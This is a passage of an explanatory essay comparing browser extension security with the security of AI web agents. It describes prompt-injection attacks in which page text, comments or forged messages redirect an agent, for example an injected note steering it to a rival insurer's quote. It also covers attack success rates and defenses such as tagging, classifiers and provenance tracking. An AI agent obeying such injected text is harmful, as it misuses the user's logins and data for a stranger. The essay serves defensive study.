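# What browser extension security teaches about securing AI agents that use the web

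## Browser extensions and web agents: their parts, powers and attackers

A browser extension is a program that a user installs to add to or change what the browser does. Common examples are ad blockers, password managers and dictionaries. Most extensions come from third parties rather than the browser's maker. *Extending a Hand to Attackers* (Kim and Lee, 2023) cites Google's figures that the Chrome Web Store has more than 180,000 extensions and that nearly half of desktop users run them.

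A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing, following links and submitting forms. Some agents are built into a browser, some control a browser from outside, and many are extensions. Agents and extensions both work on pages written by strangers, and both have powers those pages lack. Extensions raised this security problem long before agents did, and browser makers redesigned their extension platforms because of it.

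### What a web page may not do

A browser runs code from every site its user visits, so it needs rules to keep the sites apart. These rules distinguish sites by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port of a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that the http and https versions of the same address are different origins. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin may not read the data of another. If a user has webmail open in one tab and a gossip site in another, the gossip site's code cannot read the mail.

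The same-origin policy is much stricter about reading than about sending. Broadly, one origin may send information to another, because links between sites depend on it. But a hostile page can exploit this by making the browser send a request to a bank where the user is signed in, and the browser may attach the user's login cookie. W3C lists this attack, called cross-site request forgery, among the dangers that the policy cannot handle in the way it handles reading.

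For years Chrome relied partly on the renderer, the process that draws a page and runs its code, to enforce the policy. Pages from different sites often shared a renderer, so a bug in it could expose one site's data to another. The Spectre attacks, which exploit how processors work, made this worse by letting code read memory elsewhere in its own process without any browser bug. Site isolation runs each site in its own operating-system process, so a page that takes over its renderer can read only its own site's data there. Chrome turned this on for all sites on desktop in version 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, and on Android in version 77 for sites that users log into. Firefox has an equivalent. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, found that it increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13%.

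A "site" here is slightly broader than an origin. The mail and shop subdomains of one company are separate origins but a single site, so they may share a process. Reis and colleagues accepted this because up to 13.4% of page loads change their origin while running, and stricter isolation would have broken some of those pages. Even so, the protection seems strong. Kim and Lee count 196 Chrome bugs in 2022 that could have given an attacker read and write access inside a renderer, and five that would have let such an attacker escape the renderer.

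### One page load through an extension

An extension that obeyed all of these limits would be of little use. A password manager has to hold the credentials for every site, and a price-comparison tool has to read a second shop's prices while the user looks at the first. So the browser exempts extensions from part of the same-origin policy, and browser designers have to decide which part of the extension gets the exemption.

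A modern extension has a manifest, a file that declares its parts and the permissions it asks for. Its content script runs inside web pages and can read and change them. Its core runs outside web pages and holds the special powers. (Developers also call the core the background page, background script or service worker.)

Google's *Cross-origin network requests*, a guide for extension developers, uses a price lookup as its example. When the user opens a product page whose address matches a pattern in the extension's manifest, the browser injects the content script, which reads the item number from the page. The script runs in an isolated world, a separate JavaScript environment where it can access the page's contents but not its variables or functions. Google's *Content scripts* gives an example in which the page and the script each define a variable with the same name and attach it to the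 same button without interfering with each other.

The content script cannot fetch the second shop's price because the browser treats its requests as coming from the page. Chrome allowed content scripts to make such requests for some years, but withdrew the ability in stages from 2019, according to Chromium. The script now has to send a message to the core. The browser's main process relays it and labels it with the sender's identity. The core has permission for the second shop's address, so it fetches the price and sends it back. The content script then writes the price into the page.

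Google's *Message passing* tells developers to assume that an attacker may have crafted any message from a content script, because a malicious page might compromise the renderer that runs the script. The price-lookup guide therefore compares an unsafe design with a safer one. In the unsafe design, the message contains the full address to fetch, so a page that can forge the message can read any site the extension can access. In the safer design, the message contains only an item number, and the core builds the address.

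Security researchers would call the core in the unsafe design a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The core has permission for every fetch it makes but cannot tell on whose behalf it is fetching. The same thing can happen between extensions. CMSWire's *Firefox Extensions Are Malware Magnets* quotes researchers who applied the term to hostile extensions that used powerful functions from legitimate ones.

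### One task through a web agent

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues studied two open-source browsers with built-in agents and seven Chrome extensions that use language models. Their running example uses one of the browsers, BrowserOS. The user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks for an email summarizing the article.

The user types the request into a task panel beside the page, and the panel passes it to a background script. This script is part of the agent scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that sends it pages, provides its tools and carries out its actions. The scaffold gets the article's text from a content script in the first tab and sends it with the user's request to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. Some agents send a screenshot instead of the text, or send both. The model's output names an action, such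 as opening an address, clicking a button or typing into a field. The scaffold carries out the action, reads the page again and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the email is sent.

This small task reads from one site and writes to another, which the same-origin policy exists to stop pages from doing. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional extensions rarely did this, while agents do it routinely. Their claim about extensions seems overstated, given how many people use password managers. The firmer difference is that an extension's author decides in advance which data will go where, whereas with an agent that depends on the user's request and on what the pages contain.

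The Gmail step also needed no password, because the user had already signed in. Power that applies automatically to every action is called ambient authority. Google (2026) notes in its guidance for agent developers that an agent in the browser can operate within the user's authenticated session. This access is most of what makes the agent convenient, but it also means that an agent asked only to summarize an article may be able to send mail the whole time.

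The two designs line up roughly as follows.

| Job | Extension | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the page | Content script | Content script, or browser code that extracts text or takes a screenshot |
| Holding the powers | Extension core | Agent scaffold |
| Passing page data inward | Message to the core | Page text or image in the model's input |
| Choosing the next action | Code that the author wrote beforehand | Model output, produced after the model has read the page |
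| Declaring limits | Manifest | Manifest if the agent is an extension, plus its own settings and approval prompts |

The comparison is weakest in the row on choosing the next action, because an ordinary extension has no part that corresponds to the model. The model is exposed to the page, like a content script, and also directs the privileged calls, like an extension's core. Extension designers worked hard to separate those two roles.

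The layout also varies between agents. BrowserOS implements its agent as a built-in extension, so the comparison with extensions is nearly exact. Vibe, the other browser in the study by Lee and colleagues, runs its task panel in a separate renderer process and the model-related work in the browser's own processes. An agent that drives the browser from outside may have no manifest or content script.

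### From Firefox add-ons to agents in the browser

Early Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges. They could read and write any file and launch other programs, so a hostile site that exploited a bug in one could do the same. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) analyzed 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. Google had already adopted their alternative design for Chrome's extension platform, which appeared in 2009 with isolated worlds, declared permissions and privilege separation. Privilege separation keeps a program's powerful parts away from the part exposed to attackers, which is given few powers. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reports that Safari soon copied the platform and Firefox adopted parts of it.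 By 2023 all the major browsers supported extensions of this general type, and Firefox had removed its old extension interface.

The current extension platform, Manifest V3, tightens the rules further, for instance by banning several ways of running text as code. Chrome disabled extensions written for the previous version, Manifest V2, in July 2025 (Google, *Manifest V2 support timeline*). CyberInsider (2026) reported that Google removed the last of them from its store on August 31, 2026. Microsoft began moving Edge consumers to Manifest V3 in August, when 95% of the top older extensions in its store had already switched (Microsoft, 2026).

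Meanwhile, agents reached ordinary users' browsers. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) covered the best-known launch, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is no longer available. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) described two rivals as struggling too, with Perplexity's Comet losing momentum and Dia having turned to business customers.

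Web agents have largely moved into browser extensions. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome two levels of access to open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). In Chat mode it only reads them. In Work mode it can also fill out forms, send messages and download files, which makes it a full web agent. The extension also works in Edge, Opera and Brave (Belfiore, 2026, *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets*). OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an extension too, and its installation prompt may ask for access to the page debugger and permission to read and change all the user's data on all websites (OpenAI, *Codex Chrome extension*). Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension has a side panel and a choice of approval modes, which Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes. Nanobrowser, a smaller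 project, had about 50,000 users when Lee and colleagues surveyed the field in late 2025.

### Three attackers

Most research on extension security has assumed that the extension's author is honest but the code may be exploitable. Carlini and colleagues call such extensions "benign-but-buggy", and Chrome's 2009 design was meant to protect their users. The attacker controls a web page or tampers with the network, and tries to gain the extension's powers. A typical target is a price-lookup tool that fetches any address it receives. Studies differ in what they assume a malicious page can do. Some consider only a page that runs ordinary scripts, while Kim and Lee also consider one that has already taken over its renderer. Chromium's developers assume that a determined attacker can do this.

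A hostile extension poses a different problem because the user has installed it and the browser has granted its permissions, so it can misuse them without breaking through any defense. Isolated worlds and privilege separation help little here, since they protect the extension from the page. Carlini and colleagues set malicious extensions aside for this reason, saying that these call for other tactics, such as warnings, security scans of the store and user ratings. An agent's maker could also be hostile, and an honest agent may share a browser with someone else's hostile extension.

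Prompt injection is an attack specific to agents, in which the model follows text in a page, file or message as an instruction although the user did not give it. According to Google, this is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, with no firm boundary between them. The attacker needs no bug in the ordinary code, so the attack can work even when the renderer is intact, the messages are genuine and the scaffold does what its developers wrote it to do. The agent is then a confused deputy, and because of ambient authority it may be able to use every login the user has.

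The attacker does not have to own the page. Google identifies user comments on otherwise trustworthy sites as one route of attack, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to avoid sites with content from unknown users. That advice is hard to follow if someone wants an agent to read their email or compare product reviews. Google also says that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model, and recommends limits in the surrounding code, such as restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task.

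Some attacks combine these types. In one attack by Lee and colleagues, a page that has taken over its renderer forges a message to the agent's background script, which accepts it as the user's own request. All nine systems in their study were vulnerable to their attacks. They call this particular attack malicious prompt injection, but it exploits a flaw already known from extensions, in which a privileged component does not check where a message came from. Developers can fix this flaw by verifying the source of each request. That check would not stop an attack in text that reaches the model legitimately, as part of an article the user asked the agent to read.

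## Isolated worlds and the line between code and data

Isolated worlds keep a web page from tampering with an extension's content script. Browsers give every content script this protection, so agents built as extensions already have it. It works very well against hostile code, but prompt injection needs no code. Whether isolation can help against prompt injection depends on what an isolated world separates.

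### What the page and the script share

The browser keeps one copy of a page's contents as a tree of headings, links, buttons and text, called the DOM. Scripts access this tree only through wrappers, JavaScript objects that represent its elements. A page's own scripts normally share one set of wrappers and one region of memory, so any of them can change objects that the others use.

A content script gets its own memory and its own wrappers. If a page replaces the built-in function for finding a button, the replacement exists only in the page's memory, and the content script still runs its own copy of the original. If the content script then relabels the button, that change goes into the shared tree, where the page's code can read the new label and the user can see it.

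With isolated worlds, as Carlini and colleagues describe them, a web page and an extension's script never exchange pointers, meaning references to objects in memory. This prevents two kinds of attack that were common against earlier Firefox extensions. A page could tamper with the built-in functions that a privileged script relied on, or get hold of a privileged function and call it. Neither attack is possible as long as the browser's mechanism works, even if the extension's developer is careless.

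Greasemonkey, a Firefox extension that lets people run small scripts on the pages they visit, had a well-known leak of a privileged function. O'Reilly's *Hack #12. Avoid Common Pitfalls* explains that version 0.3, the first to become widely popular, attached its special functions to the page's global window object so that user scripts could call them. The page's own code could reach them there too. One of those functions could fetch data from other sites and read files on the user's disk.

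Mark Pilgrim described the flaw on July 19, 2005, and the project immediately released a version with all the special functions disabled, according to Greasemonkey's history on SourceForge. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the Greasemonkey vulnerability* (2005) that Greasemonkey needed functions that user scripts could call and websites could not. The lasting fix moved user scripts into a sandbox outside the page and let them reach its contents only through protective wrappers that Firefox was then introducing. Greasemonkey's developer Aaron Boodman, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper on Chrome's extension design, explained in eWeek's *Greasemonkey Gets Security Makeover* that page scripts could no longer get at the special functions.

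Isolated worlds have two limits that matter for agents. They are a boundary inside a single process, so a page that has taken over its renderer can cross them. They also don't make the page's contents true or harmless. For example, a price-lookup script reads whatever item number the page displays, even if that number is wrong.

### The 2012 review of Chrome extensions

Carlini and colleagues tested how well Chrome's design worked when ordinary developers used it. They manually reviewed 100 extensions: the 50 most popular in Chrome's official directory in June 2011 and 50 random ones. They first used each extension while watching its network traffic, and fed it malicious data. Then they read the source code to see whether untrusted data could end up running as code, and matched the code to the behavior they had observed. They built attacks to confirm the flaws. They also tried a commercial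 code scanner on six extensions, but it found nothing they had missed.

The review found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. Of those 40 extensions, 22 were in the popular group and 18 were in the random group, so popular extensions did no better than those in the random group. Fifty of the vulnerabilities were in extension cores and three were in content scripts. The other 17 were weaknesses that extensions added to the websites they modified.

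Three is a low number for the part of an extension that hostile pages can most easily attack. Only about 63 of the extensions had content scripts, so the rate is closer to 5% than 3%, but that is still low.

Developers do not seem to have written content scripts more carefully than core code. One common mistake is to insert untrusted data into a page as HTML, because any script in the data may then run. This mistake caused 20 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. Content scripts in six extensions contained the same mistake, but the browser ran the inserted script in the page's world instead of the extension's, so it made the website vulnerable but not the extension.

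The comparison between cores and content scripts is imperfect because they faced somewhat different attackers. Most of the core's bad data arrived over unencrypted connections, which an attacker on the same network can alter. Carlini and colleagues also say they may have missed some content-script flaws. Still, the six extensions that made the mistake and escaped its worst effects are good evidence that isolation kept the number of these flaws down.

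The review also suggests why automatic protection matters. Thirty-one extensions had at least one flaw that their developers could easily have avoided by using encrypted connections or inserting data as plain text. Isolated worlds still protected those developers' content scripts.

### Whether the protection carries over to a model

The case against relying on isolated worlds for agents has three steps:

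1. Isolated worlds work because text from a page does nothing until some program runs it as code.
2. A language model has no way of reading text that guarantees the text will do nothing.
3. So keeping the page's memory apart from the agent's does not stop the page from influencing the agent.

The 2012 results mostly support the idea that page text is inert for an extension. Two of the three content-script flaws let an attacker run code, and both arose because the script itself ran text as code. Only 14 of the 100 extensions had content scripts that ran text as code. JavaScript has a limited number of functions that do this, and the reviewers could search the source for them by name.

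Data from a page can still steer an ordinary extension, even when the page injects no code. The third content-script flaw let a page trigger an action by faking the user's clicks, and the unsafe price-lookup design lets a page choose what the core fetches by sending an address in a message. But the page can only trigger actions that the extension's author wrote, and a reviewer can check those one at a time.

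A model's possible responses to a page are much harder to review. Google points out that a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. This is why the same text can be a fact to report in one task and an order to follow in another. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) compares this with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's page. Websites defend against cross-site scripting by removing executable markup from what users submit. An injected instruction passes through this filter because it is plain text, with no markup to remove.

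An agent also cannot avoid being influenced by what it reads. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight wants the agent to choose which button to click based on the prices on the page. In an ordinary program, a developer can write code that treats each price only as a number. A general-purpose agent gets its task at run time, so it has to work out for itself which text should affect its actions and how.

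The second step looks right as a claim about guarantees, and Google concedes it. But current models ignore most of the injected instructions they encounter, as the measurements below show, so it would be a mistake to read the step as a claim about how often injections succeed.

Isolating memory does not keep an attacker's text from the model, because a content script can read an article in perfect isolation and still pass that text on unchanged. Another kind of separation could still help, since a developer can control which text the model is given when it makes a particular decision.

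### Marking, training and screening

The simplest model-level defense is to mark untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. Google calls this spotlighting and describes two versions. In the first, an agent scaffold puts special tags around the text. This adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag may be able to escape, so Google considers it suitable only for low risks. In the second, the scaffold encodes the text in Base64, which turns it into letters, digits and a few symbols. This prevents an attacker from faking the tags but uses about 33% more tokens.

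Marking untrusted text resembles the line between code and data, but nothing enforces the separation. The model has to decode Base64 text to use it, and then it processes any instructions the attacker put there. Only the developer's instruction not to follow them keeps the model from doing so.

Developers also train models to resist attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, describes a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google also trains its Gemini models on known attacks.

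Both companies also screen the text that reaches the model. Anthropic uses probes, detectors that scan page content and other tool results for likely injections. When a probe finds one, Claude gets a warning to be suspicious and to check with the user if necessary. Google's classifier runs alongside the main model and blocks actions based on content that it classifies as an attack. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model with malicious intent.

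Another kind of check examines each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic has a classifier that compares the proposed action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. Google uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to approve or veto each action. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly.

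The critic is probably the closest thing to an isolated world among these defenses, because it keeps hostile text away from one of the models making the decision. The page can still influence the decision, since the action under review comes from a planning model that has read it. The critic also has less information about the situation than the planner. It should catch a shopping agent that suddenly tries to send an email, but it might well miss one when a page's text leads it to choose a similar shirt from a different seller.

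### How often injections succeed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents, and the main ones are below. The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

| Reported | Model or product | Attacks | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker combining known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
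| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | — | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 best show that a low attack success rate depends as much on the attacks in the test as on the defense. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards let through 1.4% of attacks. Nine months later, it tested the same model, with the strongest safeguards from that November, against attacks by professional testers, and 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had changed its grading and some model settings in between, so not all of the difference comes from the attacks.

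In the same test, probes alone cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Opus 5 had a rate of 3.8% with no added safeguards, which suggests that most of the later improvement came from training. Newer probes and the action classifier together stopped the remaining attacks. Anthropic says the successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

These percentages count only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic leaves out cases where the agent's route through a site meant it never encountered the hostile text. This is a sensible way to measure resistance, but it does not measure the risk of an average browsing session.

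Results for the same model can also vary widely with the setup. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 as a browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic's safety advice for users gave a rate below 0.08% for its full configuration with Opus 4.8 in internal testing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report of the model's test results. In a stronger test by Anthropic a few weeks later, attacks still succeeded against the unprotected model 3.8% of the time.

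Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The card's summary also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Attackers can usually try more than once, which makes them far more likely to succeed than single-attempt figures suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The real figures rise more slowly, presumably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail early.

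Models have also become better at resisting prompt injection. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The success rate also depends on the task. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the earlier Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, as many web agents do, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

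All the browser-agent figures in the table come from one company testing its own products. VentureBeat's 2026 comparison of four developers found that only Anthropic had published an injection test for browser use. OpenAI had published one for connectors, which link its models to outside services, and Google had published no injection results. Readers therefore can't reliably compare Chrome's built-in agent with Claude using public figures.

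Another weakness of fixed sets of attacks is that real attackers can study a defense before choosing how to attack it. Nicholas Carlini, lead author on the 2012 review, and other researchers cited by Iqbal found that attacks adapted to published defenses can bypass them.

### Willison's objection and the vendors' answer

Twenty years after writing about Greasemonkey, Willison wrote again about powerful extensions on hostile pages. In August 2025 he said he strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Anthropic announced its pilot two days later. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company with being open about the risks but called an 11.2% attack success rate catastrophic. He had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, and he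 doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks.

The vendors largely agree with him that complete protection is not available. OpenAI, quoted by Iqbal, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Parker describes Google's aim as making attacks difficult and costly. Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target. The vendors argue that several imperfect layers can make an agent safe enough to use, and Anthropic cited its improved defenses when it opened Claude in Chrome to every paid plan.

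Willison's 11.2% figure is now badly out of date. In a year, the rate has improved greatly, to between 0 and 0.3%, against attacks that Anthropic considers stronger. In July 2026, Willison (2026) himself posted a remark by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that Opus 5 was very hard to inject successfully.

His objection in principle is harder to dismiss. Ordinary extensions were never completely safe either, and people went on using them even though 40 of the 100 in the 2012 review had vulnerabilities, but developers could repair those flaws. Of the 32 developers whom Carlini and colleagues contacted, 19 fixed theirs, and once a developer corrects a line of code, the attack that depended on it stops working. Training a model on an attack makes that attack less likely to succeed, but a different wording may still work.

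Anthropic has also used some of its progress to give the agent more freedom. The 2025 pilot asked by default before high-risk actions such as purchases. The 2026 version automatically approves actions that it judges safe, although users can turn this off. A lower success rate per attack reduces total harm by less if the agent does more on its own and many more people use it.

The vendors have the stronger argument about how fast models can improve, but they have shown only a low rate of successful attacks in tests, and Willison was asking for a guarantee. The damage from a rare successful attack depends on what the agent can do after it has been fooled, and the surrounding code can limit that.

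### Keeping track of where each element came from

Iqbal's system, INTACT, is built on the assumption that an attacker can persuade the model. It is meant to restore for the agent some of the distinctions that a browser already makes. In a browser, a heading cannot send a request or submit a form, whatever text it contains. A conventional agent loses this protection when it turns the page into one long text or a screenshot, because the words in a heading can then persuade the model to click something else.

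INTACT works in four steps:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element. It combines this with what the element can do, such as accept a click or take typed text.
2. The model looks through the page in chunks to find the part that matters for the task. It then goes through that part one element at a time.
3. For each element, the model sees the user's request, that element's own content and a short log of the steps so far. The log contains no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task needs this element and what to do with it.
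4. The scaffold carries out the step only if the element allows it. If a third party created or changed the element, the scaffold asks the user first.

In one of Iqbal's examples, a user asks an agent to open insurer A's quote on a page that compares insurance quotes. An outsider has placed a promotional note on the page with an instruction for AI assistants to open insurer B's quote instead. A conventional planner reads the whole page at once and opens B's quote. INTACT's planner reads the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, which has nothing to click. When the planner reaches the link to A's quote, the note is no longer in its input.

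It is hard to tell where a page element came from, because browsers treat anything a script writes into a page as belonging to the page's own origin, even if the script came from an advertiser. On 1,270 real landing pages from September 2026, the browser's ordinary labels assigned an average of 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT's records assigned 22.7%. Across all the pages, the ordinary labels missed 58.7% of third-party elements and 90.3% of those that accept typed text. An agent that trusted everything labeled as the site's own would therefore trust a lot of material the site did not write.

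To test the defense, Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 of these pages and told the model to obey them. The results therefore measure what a fooled agent can do, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's rates, which measure how often an agent is fooled. With a conventional planner, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and these could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

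Isolation let through only 8 of 545 attacks meant to make the agent act on a different element, but 132 of 546 attacks meant to make it type information from the page into the attacker's own field. Most of the 132 got through because the planner proposed clicking a harmless-looking button that the attacker had added. The isolated planner never copied the requested information, because it had no access to it while processing the attacker's field. The conventional planner copied it in 63.2% of these attacks.

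The drawback is that the model has less information. It cannot compare values across elements, which rules out ordinary tasks such as finding the cheapest item in a list. On 3.7% of tasks, an AI judge rated only the conventional plan appropriate. It also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, against 4.9% of the conventional ones. The judge was the same model that had made the plans, it could not reach a verdict on about a third of them, and nobody ran the plans to check that they worked. The true loss of function could easily be larger than 3.7%.

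INTACT is also slow. It made a median of 55 model calls per task, compared with one for the conventional planner, and took 83 seconds instead of 2.5. The extra cost was negligible, at about a quarter of a cent. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this.

Other defenses label untrusted parts of a page without recording who wrote them. In one that Iqbal describes, Untrusted Content Masking, the site's owner or a language model supplies the labels. A single wrong label raised its attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% of a defense that only gave the model instructions. INTACT's provenance records seem to have an advantage because they do not depend on a model's judgment.

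But INTACT trusts whatever the site delivers. A stranger's comment or product review would count as the site's content if the site's own server sent it, although this is one of the attack routes Google warns about. Looking at one element at a time would still keep the comment from directing the agent to a button elsewhere on the page, but the agent could follow a link in the comment without asking the user.

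INTACT's recording code also runs in the page's own JavaScript environment, where a hostile script could alter it. Greasemonkey had much the same problem before its developers moved user scripts out of the page. Iqbal assumes for now that pages will not interfere, and suggests building the recording code into the browser, where page scripts cannot reach it.

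## Privilege separation and the messages that cross it

INTACT's design assumes that an attacker can persuade the model, and limits the consequences. Privilege separation treats ordinary code the same way. It gives few powers to the part of a program that attackers can reach, so an attacker who takes over that part should gain very little.

Chrome's extension platform uses both privilege separation and isolation, which are easy to confuse. Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote that isolated worlds keep a website apart from an extension, while privilege separation keeps parts of the same program apart. Isolated worlds make it harder for a page to take over a content script, and privilege separation limits the damage if a page succeeds.

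The exposed part and the powerful part still have to work together, so they exchange messages. If the powerful part carries out every request it receives, anyone who can send it a message can use its powers. Much of the later research on extension security is about this problem, which agents also have.

### Chrome's two-part design

Barth and colleagues found that 76% of the Firefox extensions they studied used more powerful browser functions than they needed, which made it hard to reduce the extensions' privileges. Their new platform limited each extension's privileges and divided the extension into a content script and a core.

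In Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009), Barth described how the division shelters the core from web pages and gives the exposed content script few extra powers. In the version that Carlini and colleagues studied, the content script's only extra powers were accessing the page it was running on and sending messages to its core. The two parts run in separate operating-system processes, so they can affect each other only through messages.

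Barth claimed only that a flaw in a content script "does not necessarily leak all the extension's privileges". How much leaks depends on how the core handles messages, which was up to the extension's developer. Eight months earlier, in a blog post called *content scripts in chromium* (2009), Aaron Boodman had warned developers to validate messages carefully, because a malicious page could send them in exactly the same way as a content script. He had modeled the arrangement on Chromium, where renderers are untrusted and have to go through the browser's main process to do anything important. But browser engineers write the checks in Chromium's main process, while each extension's developer writes the checks in its core.

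Boodman hoped Chromium could completely isolate content scripts from a page's JavaScript. Developers would then not have to validate messages so carefully, he wrote, and content scripts could safely have more powers of their own. Chrome did build this isolation, in the form of isolated worlds. It stops a page's ordinary scripts from posing as the content script, but it does not stop a page that has taken over the renderer it shares with the content script.

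### How the boundary held up in 2012

Carlini and colleagues had few real cases to test privilege separation on, because isolated worlds worked so well. Only two of the 100 extensions they studied had content-script flaws that let an attacker run code. In both, the core would fetch any address the content script requested and send back the result. An attacker could have used this to read other sites' data, which the same-origin policy exists to prevent, but would not have gained all of the core's powers.

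The reviewers therefore also examined another 61 extensions whose content scripts had no such flaws, and asked which core powers an attacker could use by sending messages if they somehow took over those scripts. In 38 of the extensions, the attacker could have used none. Of the other 23 (38%), four would have given the attacker all of their permissions, nine the ability to make requests to other sites, five control of the browser's tabs, and five some other power.

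AdBlock was one of the worst cases. Its content script was allowed to run a set of functions in the core, choosing each by name. The developers assumed the name would always be one of theirs, but the core looked it up in a much larger collection that included the browser's own function for running text as code. A hijacked content script could therefore have done anything the core could do. Checking the name against a fixed list of allowed names would have prevented this.

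The developer of another extension, Web Developer, accidentally gave its content script a way to get full powers. The content script could post short notices in a pop-up window that belonged to the core. The notices were supposed to be text, but the core inserted them as HTML, so a hijacked content script could have included a script in one.

Some hostile data bypassed the message channel. Browser functions such as those for tabs and history give an extension's core the titles and addresses of pages, and a page's owner can put anything in the title. Five core vulnerabilities came from such data. The Speeddial extension, for example, listed recently closed pages and inserted their titles into one of its privileged pages without sanitizing them. Privilege separation could not prevent this because its designers had expected hostile data to arrive through the content script. An agent that gives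 its model a list of open tabs has the same weakness, even if it filters everything on the pages.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that extensions rarely needed privilege separation. Isolated worlds already stopped most attacks by web pages, and 44 of the 50 core vulnerabilities came from data or scripts that the core loaded over unencrypted connections. They thought privilege separation could be a valuable defense on other platforms, but not the only one. Their conclusion about extensions depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker controls a page's scripts or the network but not the renderer. If a page can take over its renderer, isolated worlds no longer protect the content script, and the 38% figure then applies.

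### Extensions that take messages from web pages

An attacker doesn't have to hijack a content script if the extension accepts messages from the page itself. Browsers deliberately let a page exchange messages with a content script that listens for them, and in Chrome and Opera an extension can also list websites that may send messages directly to its core.

Somé (2019), in *EmPoWeb*, ran an automated analyzer on 78,315 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Opera. It flagged 3,996 in which a message from a page might reach a sensitive function. Somé reviewed these by hand, tested attacks on them, and found 197 that web pages could exploit. Of these, 63 let a page get around the same-origin policy, 19 let it run code inside the extension, and 8 gave it the user's cookies. About 55% of the 197 had fewer than 1,000 users, but eRail.in, which had more than 400,000, let any web page read all of the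 user's cookies and request data from any site.

The 197 extensions are about one in 400 of those analyzed, but this rate isn't directly comparable to the 38% from 2012. Somé counted extensions that an ordinary page could already exploit, while the 2012 reviewers asked what an attacker could do after taking over the content script. Somé also treats the count as a lower bound because the analyzer missed some cases.

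Many of these openings looked deliberate. In 72% of the 197 extensions, only particular websites could exploit the opening, and Somé thought that most of the messages needed to do so were too simple for the access to be accidental. For example, 31 very similar wallpaper extensions let one website read the user's browsing history, bookmarks and list of installed extensions. Privilege separation can't protect users from a developer who deliberately shares the core's powers. Even when the developer has good reason to trust the website, any third-party script running on that site can use the same access.

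Firefox removed all the extensions that Somé reported, and Opera removed all but two.

### Three duties left to developers

Kim and Lee studied what happens when a page has already taken over its renderer. They examined the 20 most-used extensions from each browser store they could collect from, plus extensions bundled with browsers, and later added more password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. They found 59 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, some of which had more than 10 million users.

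The vulnerabilities came from three duties that the platform leaves to developers:

- The core has to check that each message comes from a content script entitled to make the request.
- The extension must not keep sensitive data in its shared storage, because content scripts can read and change what is there.
- The extension must not put sensitive data in a content script's memory.

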